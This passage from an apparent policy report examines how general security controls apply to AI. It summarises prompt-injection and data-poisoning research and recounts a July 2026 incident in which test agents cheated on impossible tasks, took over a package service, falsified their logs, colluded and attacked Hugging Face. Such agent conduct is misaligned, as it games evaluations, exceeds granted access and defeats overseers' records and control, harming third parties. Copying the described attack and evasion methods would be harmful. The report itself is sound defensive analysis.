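If the office then trains the model further on classified reports, the new weights may contain secrets, because language models can memorize and repeat passages from their training data. The cautious course is to classify the weights at the level of the most sensitive report and let only people cleared for all the reports use the model. Otherwise a user without clearance for a report could obtain its secrets by asking the model.

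The size of the model no longer offers much protection either. Engineers often adapt a model by training a small add-on file and leaving the original weights unchanged. If the original weights are public, a thief needs to steal only the add-on. A 100-megabyte add-on would take about 13 minutes to copy at 1 megabit per second, compared with 93 days for a one-terabyte model. Officials should therefore base the traffic limit on the size of the part that is not public.

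### Which measures need AI-specific text

| Measure | Degree of sharing | What the text for AI has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption at rest and in transit; two-person approval; fewer copies; file fingerprints | Shared | Nothing, once weights are on the list of protected assets |
| Limits on outbound traffic | Tailored | How to estimate the compressed size, and a limit that covers all servers together |
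| Decryption only on hardware that proves what software it runs | Tailored | Coverage of accelerators and the links between them |
| Classification according to the source material | Tailored | Weights and add-on files count as derived from their training data |
| Repeating a sample of the model's calculations to find hidden data | AI-specific component | The whole requirement |
| Defences against distillation | AI-specific component | The means of recognizing it and of making answers less useful for training |

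The purpose of the traffic limit can be written as a requirement that does not mention AI. The department could require that copying the smallest useful version of a designated asset take longer than the contractor needs to detect and stop the theft. This requirement would apply equally to an archive of satellite images. A traffic limit would not be enough to meet it for a small file, so the contractor would have to isolate the file or keep it in sealed hardware.

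The two AI-specific components are less ready to become contract requirements. Repeating a model's calculations is still at the prototype stage, and the published tests used models with at most 32 billion weights. The department could require contractors to look for data hidden in answers and report how much their method would miss, without prescribing the method.

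## Whether a trained model can be tested and repaired like code

A model that nobody has stolen can still do what an attacker wants. It may follow instructions hidden in a document, or someone may have tampered with the data that trained it. For ordinary software, security staff deal with flaws in a cycle of four steps. Suppose a parts database lets anyone who enters an overlong part number run commands on the server:

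1. A tester finds the flaw.
2. The tester reports it, and an authorized body gives it an identifier in the public list of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that everyone who runs the database can look it up.
3. The maker corrects the faulty lines of code and releases a patch.
4. The tester repeats the attack on the patched version to confirm that it fails.

A control in SP 800-53 requires organizations to identify, report and correct flaws, and to test updates before installing them. This process works unchanged for the ordinary code in an AI system, such as the program that passes users' requests to the model. It is harder to apply to the model itself, because the model's behaviour comes from training and there is usually no faulty line of code to correct.

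### Why prompt injection has no complete fix

SQL injection, in which a visitor types a database command where a website expects a name, has a complete fix called parameterised queries. The website sends the database a command with a blank for the name, then sends the name separately. The command is already set by then, so the database treats anything in the blank as plain text. This stops even injection attacks that nobody has invented yet, because it doesn't depend on recognising them.

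In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explains why language models have no such fix. A model receives the developer's instructions and any documents as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token, with no separate channel for commands. If a recruiter uses a model to score job applications, an applicant can hide a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may do so.

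Developers can make prompt injection less likely to work by labelling documents as data, training the model to give priority to its instructions, or adding a filter that looks for attacks. But these measures all depend on software interpreting the text correctly. David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and suggests treating a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf.

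*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, describes agent hijacking as the latest form of an old problem, the failure to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. This gives some support to the case for general rules, but earlier forms of the problem had a reliable solution and agent hijacking does not.

### How often attacks succeed

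CAISI measured the problem in January 2025 with AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces in which an agent handles emails, bookings, messages and payments. The agent receives a legitimate task and comes across data containing an attacker's hidden instruction. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out that instruction.

The agent ran on a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that resisted known attacks much better than the previous version. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on some of the office tasks and measuring them on others. The best new attack worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three workplaces, which the testers had not used to develop them.

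Anthropic's improvement was real but mostly limited to attacks that people already knew. A tester who followed the usual cycle and repeated only those attacks would have recorded the flaw as nearly fixed.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, larger test, a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent performed a harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final answer. Every model was hijacked at least once, and the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers treat these rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind because participants could see the conversation before writing an attack, which real attackers often cannot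 do.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by autumn 2026, these human attacks from the competition worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, then built a stronger attacker, a group of AI agents that try out attacks, share notes and build on one another's best attempts. It could reliably hijack models that had seemed robust.

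In that experiment, the researchers turned off the defences outside the Gemini models, so the models had less protection than they would in use. The attacker's goals were also harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, which a model has less reason to refuse than dangerous ones. Most important for testing, however, the same models became easier to hijack as the attacking agents became more capable, so a test result can go out of date even if nobody changes the model.

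*BrowseSafe++* (2026) compares fixed and adapted attacks on newer models. Its researchers tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks, making up to 64 attack attempts on each and revising the attack after each failure. The fixed attacks worked on no more than 4% of tasks for any agent, while the adapted ones worked on between 31% and 95%. Some of that increase comes from the extra attempts.

Filters have a similar weakness, and they can also make an agent less useful. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested one on DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a Chinese model. The filter stopped every fixed attack, but adapted attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%.

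| Target | Fixed attacks | Adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (CAISI, January 2025) | 11% | 81% |
| Sonnet 5 (*BrowseSafe++*, October 2026) | 2% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 (*BrowseSafe++*, October 2026) | 0.5% | 65% |
| Five other models (*BrowseSafe++*, October 2026) | At most 4% | 79–95% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro with a filter (*AutoDojo*, June 2026) | 0% | 8% |

The tests used different tasks and numbers of attempts, so the rows do not rank the models. The gap within each row is more informative. In *BrowseSafe++*, GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate against fixed attacks, but its rate against adapted attacks was more than twice Sonnet 5's. An official choosing between the two on the fixed test alone would have picked the model that was weaker against adapted attacks.

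### What a passing test is worth

A low rate per attempt is less reassuring if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

An attacker would need 460 attempts for a 90% chance of success at the competition's lowest success rate, 0.5%, and 26 attempts at its highest, 8.5%. An automated attacker could make either number of attempts quickly unless the system limited them.

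Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can mislead. When CAISI made 25 attempts at each of five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, while the formula would have predicted near certainty. Some tasks were much harder to trigger than others, and repetition helped less with those. But in the competition, the number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

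If 300 independent attacks on a model all fail, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below about 1%. This limit applies only to attacks like the ones tested, and a better attacker could succeed much more often.

For ordinary code, the result of the final step is a yes or no, because the old attack either works on the patched program or doesn't. For a model, the result should be a rate, together with:

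- the number of attempts;
- whether the attackers could adapt to the model and its defences;
- the tools and models the attackers used;
- the date of the test;
- the share of ordinary work the system could still do.

The last item prevents a contractor from passing by installing a filter that makes the system useless. The date matters because attackers improve, so the department would need to repeat the test periodically and after each update.

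### Limiting the damage outside the model

Even if nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore hidden instructions, the system's owner can restrict what the model can do when it follows them. David C recommends assuming that an attacker can use every tool the model can use, and designing the system so that the worst result is tolerable. The restrictions should be in ordinary code, which applies the same rule every time, whatever an attacker writes.

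David C points to a design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, known as CaMeL, which divides the work between two models:

1. One model sees the user's request but no outside documents. It writes a short program that sets out the steps of the task.
2. A second model reads the documents and extracts the information the program needs. It has no access to tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program, keeps track of which information came from outside, and blocks any step that breaks a written rule.

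Suppose an officer asks the system to find the date of an inspection in a supplier's email and add it to a calendar. An instruction hidden in the email might make the second model report the wrong date, but it can't add a step that forwards the officer's files, because the first model has already written the program. The design is less suited to tasks whose steps can't be predicted. If the officer asks the system to do whatever the email requests, the first model can't write the program without knowing what the email contains.

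The evidence for external restrictions is promising but limited. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, a system that checks each use of a tool against written rules. Without Progent, attacks succeeded 58% of the time in a simulated messaging application and 19% of the time in a banking one. With Progent, the average success rate across three applications was 4.2% for a standard attack and 2.6% for one adapted to the defence. However, the adapted attack used a single handwritten template rather than a long automated search like Google DeepMind's. The researchers call the contrast with defences inside the model suggestive but not conclusive.

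The success of an attack also depends on how the user words the task. In *AutoDojo*'s banking tests on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the user specified the task fully and 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action to the agent. An office could therefore reduce its risk by giving agents narrower tasks, without changing the model.

External restrictions do much less to protect the content of an answer. *BrowseSafe++* separates attacks that change something in an application from those that only change what the agent tells the user. Against Sonnet 5, adapted attacks of the first kind succeeded on 7.9% of tasks, and those of the second kind on 40.6%. An intelligence office could remove all of a model's tools and still receive a summary that an adversary had influenced. For important decisions, someone would have to check the answer against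 the original documents.

Monitoring can help because an attacker often needs several attempts. David C suggests watching for failed attempts to use tools, which may show that someone is refining an attack. The general monitoring controls already cover this, with an explanation of what to record. But an attacker who can use the same model elsewhere could practise where the department can't see. In *BrowseSafe++*, attacks succeeded against all seven agents on 284 of the tasks, which suggests that different models share weaknesses. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat the more robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones.

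These defences draw on both general and AI-specific practice. NIST's January 2026 request for comments on agents (Federal Register, 2026) mentions least privilege and zero trust alongside newer approaches, such as training a model to rank instructions by their source. Requirements for ordinary software and AI can share the principle of restricting a component that might misbehave. For AI, the drafter would have to explain to contractors that they should treat the model as such a component even when it has passed its tests.

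### Poisoned training data

Prompt injection happens while a system is running, but an attacker can also plant a flaw during training by poisoning the data. The attacker often aims to create a backdoor, which leaves the model working normally until a particular word or situation triggers it. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the public web, so an attacker may only have to publish poisoned examples and wait for a developer to collect them.

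*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

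A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If the attacker had needed 0.1%, as in some earlier research, that would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length for this model.

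Gibberish is simple and easy to notice, however. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a more dangerous behaviour. They trained models with up to 4 billion weights on partly poisoned text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a certain company's name, which was supposed to make the agent download and run the attacker's program.

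The clean training did not remove the backdoor. The largest model produced the harmful command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of the test requests, compared with 13.1% for the smallest model. The poisoned models never produced it on a separate set of ordinary requests, and the largest ones averaged 58.5% on standard tests of ability, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. An acceptance test that measured only normal performance would have missed the backdoor.

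This attack needed far more poisoned documents than the 250 in the other result. The main experiments poisoned 0.1% of the training text, or roughly 500,000 documents. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, a backdoor with a rarer trigger worked on only 1.4% of requests. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable because the attack's success rate rose with model size, but they tested only much smaller models.

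Searching the data for poison may not work either. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a model instructed to favour a person, country or religion wrote short answers to everyday questions. The researchers removed every answer that seemed to refer to the chosen subject, but other models trained on the remaining answers still came to favour it.

Draganov and colleagues tried 11 ways of cleaning the data, including having a model that knew exactly how the attack worked look for suspicious answers and having a model rewrite every answer. None reliably stopped the attack. Audits of the finished models sometimes detected it, but did worse when the behaviour needed a trigger. The main experiments used entirely poisoned data, so they are most relevant to a developer who buys or downloads a complete set of examples from an untrustworthy source.

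The results also conflict on what determines whether poisoning succeeds. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered and the percentage did not, whereas Draganov and colleagues found the opposite for their attack. The difference may come from the behaviour being targeted, the stage of training or the kind of poison. Whatever the reason, the department should not treat any fixed amount of bad data as harmless.

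Removing a backdoor is as difficult as detecting one. Souly and colleagues found that further clean training slowly weakened one of their backdoors, but Hu and colleagues' backdoor still worked after clean training. The surest remedy is to retrain from a version of the model that predates the poisoned data, which could be very expensive and requires knowing which data was poisoned. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking an agent's commands before they run. This check, which also limits the damage from prompt injection, could stop a backdoor even if nobody has found its trigger.

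### What signatures and component lists prove

A file's fingerprint shows whether anyone has altered it, and a digital signature also shows who published it. The publisher signs the fingerprint with a secret key, and the buyer checks the signature with the publisher's public key. Like the fingerprint check, the signature requirement can be exactly the same for AI models and other software.

A provenance record documents the data, code and machines used to produce a software product, and a software bill of materials lists the product's components and their versions. For AI, both can include the training data and any earlier model that the developer built on.

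| Record | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | The holder of the publisher's key signed this exact file, and nobody has changed it since | Whether the model was sound when the publisher signed it |
| Provenance record | What the developer recorded about how it made the model, if the record is signed | Whether the record is complete and the data was clean |
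| Bill of materials | Which components the supplier has declared | Whether a declared component contains a hidden flaw |

Suppose a developer unknowingly collects 250 poisoned web pages, trains a model on them and signs the result. The signature is valid, the provenance record correctly names the web collection, and the bill of materials lists every component. The department could check all three and still install a model with a backdoor.

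A publisher can also sign ordinary software without noticing malicious code in it. But an inspector with the source code can read it, rebuild the program and, if the publisher has made this possible, confirm that the result matches the signed file. Reading a model's training data may not reveal poisoned data. Repeating the training would cost too much for a large model, and small rounding differences would probably produce different weights. The buyer therefore has to rely more on the developer's records.

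Those records, like the web addresses and dates that ETSI recommends noting, are most useful after someone reports a poisoned source. The developer has to log and sign the data as it enters training, because it may be impossible to reconstruct the list later. Hu and colleagues likewise argue that the origin of training data should count as part of an agent's security. The general control on records of origin is the basis for this tracking, but the duty to trace data into particular models exists only because models learn from data.

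### Giving a model's flaws an identifier

CISA's Lai and Spring wanted AI developers to use the same identifiers for flaws as other software makers. This is easy when the flaw is in a code library. A CVE entry names the product, describes the flaw and usually lists the affected versions, so an administrator can compare the entry with an inventory and see which machines need the patch.

A flaw in a model's behaviour is harder to delimit than a flaw in code. If a sentence in an email makes an agent forward a file, and a reworded sentence does the same, it is unclear whether the agent has one flaw or two. If the sentence works on seven companies' models, it is also unclear which company has to correct it. The developer may only be able to say that a new version fails less often. A useful entry would therefore describe the unwanted behaviour, the conditions that produce it, and how often the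 attack succeeds on each version tested.

Support for the CVE list has been uncertain. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*, reported a plan to put CISA's role into law after trouble with the programme's contract in 2025. The department could use CVE identifiers where they exist but would need its own record for model flaws that do not fit the list.

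The May 2026 draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would create such a record by setting up one programme for reporting, tracking and correcting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department. Its definition of a vulnerability includes a "systemic issue" that could lead to unauthorized or unintended behaviour. That is broad enough to cover prompt injection and probably poisoned training data, neither of which requires faulty code.

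The definition of an incident is also broad, covering cases where an AI system causes unintended harm, operates outside its approved limits or performs much worse than it should. It includes near misses, where the system could foreseeably have caused significant harm but did not. Near misses matter for models because a failed attack may work after a little rewording.

Under the draft, a designated official would receive the reports, put them in a standard form and decide who must respond:

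| Level | What the draft would require |
|---|---|
| Local | A local response |
| Programme | The official coordinates any fixes, new tests or limits on use |
| Whole department | The same coordination, plus a written plan of correction and a check before the system stays in operational use |

Military staff, civilian employees and contractors could report problems in good faith without retaliation from the department. The programme would also need a way to obtain logs and information about models quickly. The company that hosts a commercial model may hold the logs, so the department would have to secure access in the contract.

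The check at the highest level would confirm that the department had implemented the measures in its plan, but the draft does not expressly require proof that they work. An office could install a filter against prompt injection, show that it was running and resume using the system, even if an adapted attack still got through. The draft lets the official order new tests but does not require them. Requiring testers to repeat the attack and adapt it to the new measures would close this gap.

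MeriTalk's report on the committee's vote for the bill listed the programme among the technology provisions. The House passed its bill in July, and on 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that the two chambers had negotiated, which may differ from the May draft. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a separate Senate bill that would direct the department to create new reporting requirements for large AI contractors. Such requirements could matter when a developer finds flaws in its own model before the department encounters them.

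### Which steps carry over to models

| Step | Degree of sharing | What a trained model requires |
|---|---|---|
| Check that nobody has altered the file | Shared | Nothing extra |
| Find flaws | Tailored | Testers who adapt their attacks and make repeated attempts |
| Report and identify flaws | Tailored | A description of the behaviour, with success rates for each version |
| Correct flaws | Tailored | Retraining where it helps, and restrictions outside the model where it does not |
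| Confirm the correction | AI-specific component | A measured success rate against new attacks, which expires after a set period |
| Trace training data | AI-specific component | Signed records that link each source of data to the models trained on it |

The duty to correct flaws can keep its general wording because it already allows for measures other than a patch. When a maker has no patch ready for an ordinary program, administrators often block access to the faulty feature until one arrives. Restrictions around a model work similarly but may have to be permanent.

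Confirming the correction needs a new requirement because the department has to decide what failure rate it can accept, a question that seldom arises when a patch either works or doesn't. A single rate for all models would make little sense, because a 1% chance of a hijack might be tolerable in a system that drafts meeting notes for someone to check, but not in one that can order ammunition. The official who authorizes the whole system is better placed to set the limit than the assessor who tests only the model, because the harm depends on what the rest of the system lets the model do.

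## Whether AI agents fit rules written for users and programs

Most of the restrictions that limit the damage from a hijacked model are access rules, which set who or what may open a file, use a tool or reach a network. These rules were written for two kinds of actor, people and programs. People use judgement, so their employers vet them, train them and can punish misconduct. Programs follow their code, so their owners test the code and give each program only the access it needs. The Defense Department's identity rules also separate people from "non-person entities" such as servers, devices and programs.

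An AI agent fits neither the rules written for users nor those written for programs. Suppose a logistics office tells an agent to find out why a shipment is late. The agent chooses which databases to search, whom to message and what to try next if a search fails, as a clerk would, and nobody can predict those choices by reading its code. But it has no background to investigate and no career to lose, and the office can run a thousand copies of it at once. An instruction hidden in a supplier's email can also redirect it.

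### The July 2026 incident

The most detailed evidence of what agents can do inside a boundary comes from OpenAI. In July 2026 the company was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to isolate from the internet and from one another. The test's developers had accidentally included some impossible tasks, and many of the agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

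METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, sent two researchers to OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through an internal service that supplied them with software packages, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They seem to have been looking mainly for clues about how the test was scored, and their recorded reasoning shows they recognized that the attack was outside their task.

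In its own technical report, OpenAI traces the problem back to May:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training runs start leaving notes for one another in the package service |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff link it to ExploitGym, but those on call advise that the run need not stop |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken administrator control of the service. They take it offline and make repairs |
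| 7 July | Security tests resume |
| 8–9 July | Agents build a new message board and reach the internet through another flaw in the service |
| 11–13 July | Agents run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and download four private code repositories |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI receives new alerts, links its agents to the attack and stops the test |

To measure the models' full hacking ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that its commercial products use. In a later experiment, adding ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often an ordinary office agent would misbehave, but better evidence of what a capable agent can do when it misbehaves.

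### How six controls hold up

| Control | What it takes for granted | Result for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Each user or program can have its own account | The text holds |
| Least privilege | The owner knows what access the job needs | Needs a new parameter for how long access lasts and for which task |
| Separation of duties | Two individuals act independently | Fails if both are agents |
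| Audit logs | The actor cannot easily alter the record | The text holds if a stricter existing version applies |
| Insider-threat monitoring | An insider is a person | Fails, apart from the monitoring of activity |
| Network isolation | Most of what is inside the boundary is not hostile | Needs a new parameter for the attacker to expect inside |

#### Identity

SP 800-53 requires a unique identity for each user and for the services and applications an organization selects. It also requires systems to link a running process to the user it acts for. As written, these rules cover agents.

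Organizations ignore the existing rules for users and programs. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, describes most identity problems with agents as the ones security staff have faced for decades. People share their passwords with agents, so if a file disappears, the log can't show whether the person or the agent deleted it. Developers also give agents long-lived keys that work for anyone who obtains them.

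NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. Existing standards can do much of this. OAuth 2.0, for example, lets a user grant a program limited access without sharing a password. If an agent exists for ten minutes, its credentials should expire about as quickly, and the department can require this by setting a value in a general control. In September, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting access tokens, the digital passes that programs present to online services. The guidelines apply to online services in general, so they would protect agents' tokens as well.

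In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask whether an agent's identity should be fixed or change with each task. The answer matters for authorization because an office could replace the model behind an account and get very different behaviour under the same name. The paper does not cover agents from untrusted outside sources, so it would not help a supply office decide how to treat a request from a contractor's agent.

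The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST has since published a summary of the comments and, in October, a second blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The project is still at an early stage. The NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs it, lists it as soliciting comments on its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The centre plans a practice guide with worked examples, which would help contractors but would not bind them.

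#### Least privilege

The general least-privilege control allows users, and processes acting for them, only the access they need for their assigned tasks. An administrator can list the files an ordinary program opens, but the files an agent will open depend on choices it has not yet made. Booth, Fisher and colleagues ask how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict the actions an agent will need to take.

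One option is to grant an agent access for a single task and withdraw it afterwards. An agent looking for a late shipment could read that shipment's records for an hour, and would have to make a new request to see anything else. The requirement would stay the same, but the department would have to add limits on time and purpose that the general text leaves out.

An agent that can read several sources can also reveal more than any one of them contains. With access to fuel orders, leave rosters and port schedules, it might work out when a unit will deploy, even though none of those records is secret. The concept paper asks how to rate the sensitivity of the combined answer and how to check that the user may see it. Analysts already create this problem when they combine records, but an agent can combine them in seconds for anyone who asks.

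An agent may also find a way around tight permissions. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited access may gain more by exploiting a flaw or finding forgotten credentials. In July, agents built the message board with only the permissions they needed to install packages. An assessor who compared those permissions with the agents' task would have found no excess permissions to remove.

#### Separation of duties

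Organizations divide sensitive work so that no one can complete it alone. A clerk who requests a payment, for instance, cannot also approve it. This works because two people rarely share a motive for fraud, and each risks punishment for going along with the other.

The separation-of-duties control in SP 800-53 refers to the duties of "individuals", so it does not clearly cover agents. If one agent requested payments and another approved them, each with its own account, an assessor might accept the arrangement. But if both agents are copies of the same model, they have the same weights and may make the same mistake or follow the same hidden instruction.

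AI agents may also cooperate without being told to. Wijk and colleagues examined 533 agents that were active on the message board around the time of the attack, and more than 90% quickly joined in. The agents' reasoning showed that they were generally inclined to help their "peers", and some ran experiments for the group that were likely to make them fail their own tasks. Two models did most of this, so the result may not apply to agents from different developers, but it is still a good reason not to count two agents as two people.

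The department could require at least one party to be a person, or ordinary code that enforces a written rule. People are a weaker check than they seem because they tire of being asked for approval. NIST compares the problem to an attack in which criminals send an employee repeated log-in requests until the employee approves one. An office should therefore save human approval for actions that could do serious harm, such as releasing funds or deleting records.

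#### Audit logs

General controls require organizations to record important actions and protect the records from alteration. In the July incident, agents worked hard to alter their records because they wrongly believed an automatic scorer would read them. They found a way to make the record show one command while the computer ran another. Wijk and colleagues found signs of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the cases they noticed were small tests, though they could not rule out having missed better-hidden ones.

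At least as of 13 July, the agents could not erase anything already in the main record. Some changed the copies on their own machines, but OpenAI kept the real transcripts elsewhere. SP 800-53 has an optional addition that calls for storing logs on a physically separate system, but the civilian baselines apply it only to high-impact systems. The department could extend it to every system that runs agents. It would also need to record commands at a point the agents can't reach, because separate storage doesn't help if an entry is false when it arrives.

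The volume of logs is also a problem. The investigators spent about $400,000 worth of computing credits in six days and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. An office that keeps perfect logs of a thousand agents meets the control but may still be unable to find out what the agents did.

#### Insider-threat monitoring

The US government's security glossary defines an insider as a *person* with authorized access. Insider threat programmes look at factors such as debts, foreign contacts and changes in behaviour at work, most of which have no equivalent for an AI agent. The nearest substitute for vetting is to test the model before use, but testing can miss a backdoor.

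The part that covers monitoring network activity applies better to AI agents. OpenAI's general monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, more than a week before the attack began, but people failed to respond properly. Under its new plan, OpenAI expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The department could apply the same rule to alerts about a compromised payroll server.

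When models write out their reasoning, it can be monitored too, and this monitoring would be an AI-specific component. OpenAI believes that its current system for scanning this reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI is judging in hindsight, but the claim is plausible because the agents that tried to disguise their actions did not seem to try to disguise their reasoning. Later models might reveal less in their reasoning.

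Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that the federal definitions of a security incident do not fit an authorized agent that causes harm, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). The legal definition centres on harm done "without lawful authority" or in breach of security policy. If an agent deletes a database using permissions its owner gave it, the owner could argue that nothing reportable happened. The broader definition in the House's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 would cover such cases for the department.

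### Which general control would have stopped the attack

Separate accounts would probably not have been enough to stop the agents from setting up message boards. In May, the agents used a credential that OpenAI had given to many of them, which breaks an old rule against sharing credentials. But OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research workloads on 5–6 July, and agents had a new message board running on 8 July. Separate accounts would have made it easier to see which agent wrote each message.

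A better candidate is the control that requires systems to prevent unintended transfers of information through shared resources. It is part of the moderate civilian baseline, so it is not an unusual requirement. The package service was a shared resource, and Wijk and colleagues understand that its makers did not design it to keep users' activity separate. If each agent had received its own read-only copy of the packages, the 1,200 agents could not have made contact through the service. A single agent might still have reached the internet, but it would have had to complete every step of the attack itself, whereas in the actual attack different agents supplied different steps.

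The control on network boundaries, which requires organizations to refuse all traffic they have not approved, would have blocked the route more directly. OpenAI applied it to the agents' own machines, where it stopped one agent from connecting to the internet directly. The agent then went through the package service, which had a path to the internet. If staff had loaded approved packages into a service with no such path, the agents could not have used it to get out, even after taking control of it. OpenAI now prohibits high-risk workloads from reaching the internet even indirectly.

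SP 800-53 requires organizations to contain an incident and remove its cause before they recover. On 5 July OpenAI knew that agents had taken over the package service, yet it restarted the security tests two days later. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board. Keeping the tests closed until they did was the surest and simplest remedy, and would have prevented the July attack even if no one had found the next flaw first.

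These judgements rest mostly on OpenAI's account of its own network. Wijk and colleagues agreed not to assess the company's safeguards, so no independent party has published a test of which of them would have worked.

### Bad isolation or a new kind of insider

The incident can be read as a series of familiar mistakes. OpenAI shared a credential, let a supporting service become a way out, and carried on after a warning. Hugging Face users had left credentials on the public internet. OpenAI itself writes that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions" and that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication matter as much as ever. On this reading, the department needs to enforce the rules it already has.

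The other reading starts from the failure of the repairs. On 5–6 July OpenAI blocked the vulnerable paths, restricted requests to the service and reported the flaw to the maker, as a competent security team normally would after a breach. Within three days agents had found another flaw that nobody knew about. Ordinary isolation depends on most programs inside the boundary not searching for a way out and on the team having time to patch between attacks, and neither condition was met here. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

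METR has documented dozens of further incidents across all the major AI companies, and Anthropic has reported agents that escaped from isolated test environments to cheat, according to The Decoder. These reports make it harder to blame one company's settings, but they could also mean that the whole industry isolates its agents badly.

On the evidence, the second reading describes the threat better, at least for highly capable agents with their safeguards off. Routine security maintenance might have stopped this attack, but it would not have removed the unknown flaws or the agents' ability to find them. OpenAI has drawn the same conclusion, and its new design puts several independent barriers behind each workload, service and machine in case any one of them is compromised.

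That reading does not require a separate rulebook for agents. Analysts who study captured computer viruses already assume that the program is hostile, and SP 800-53 has a control for the "detonation chambers" in which they open suspicious files. Such a chamber usually holds a program briefly and gives it nothing useful, whereas an agent may work for days and needs tools. A general requirement could still cover both by telling organizations to design isolation for the most skilled actor they expect *inside* the boundary. For a payroll program, that actor might be ordinary malware, while for a leading model it would be comparable to a team of experts working around the clock.

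### What the Defense Department has said about agents

The department does not seem to have published access rules specifically for agents. Its closest statement is the allied guidance on agents from May 2026, which the NSA helped to write. In a passage quoted by TinyFish, an AI company, the agencies tell organizations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". This guidance is advice, and its priorities are in tension with Hegseth's statement that "speed wins".

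An office that deploys an agent today would probably register it as a non-person entity and give it credentials much like a server's. Extending this arrangement across agencies would be harder. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that the government had no unified system for establishing the identity of AI agents (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026). An Army agent requesting records from a civilian agency's database may therefore have no identity that the database can check.

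NIST's planned overlays for agents could supply some of the missing text. Until then, the department could at least require each office to name a person responsible for each agent it runs, with the authority to shut it down. The general controls on accounts already call for account managers, so the department would only need to add a sentence extending them to agents.

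## Which AI systems should face the strictest rules

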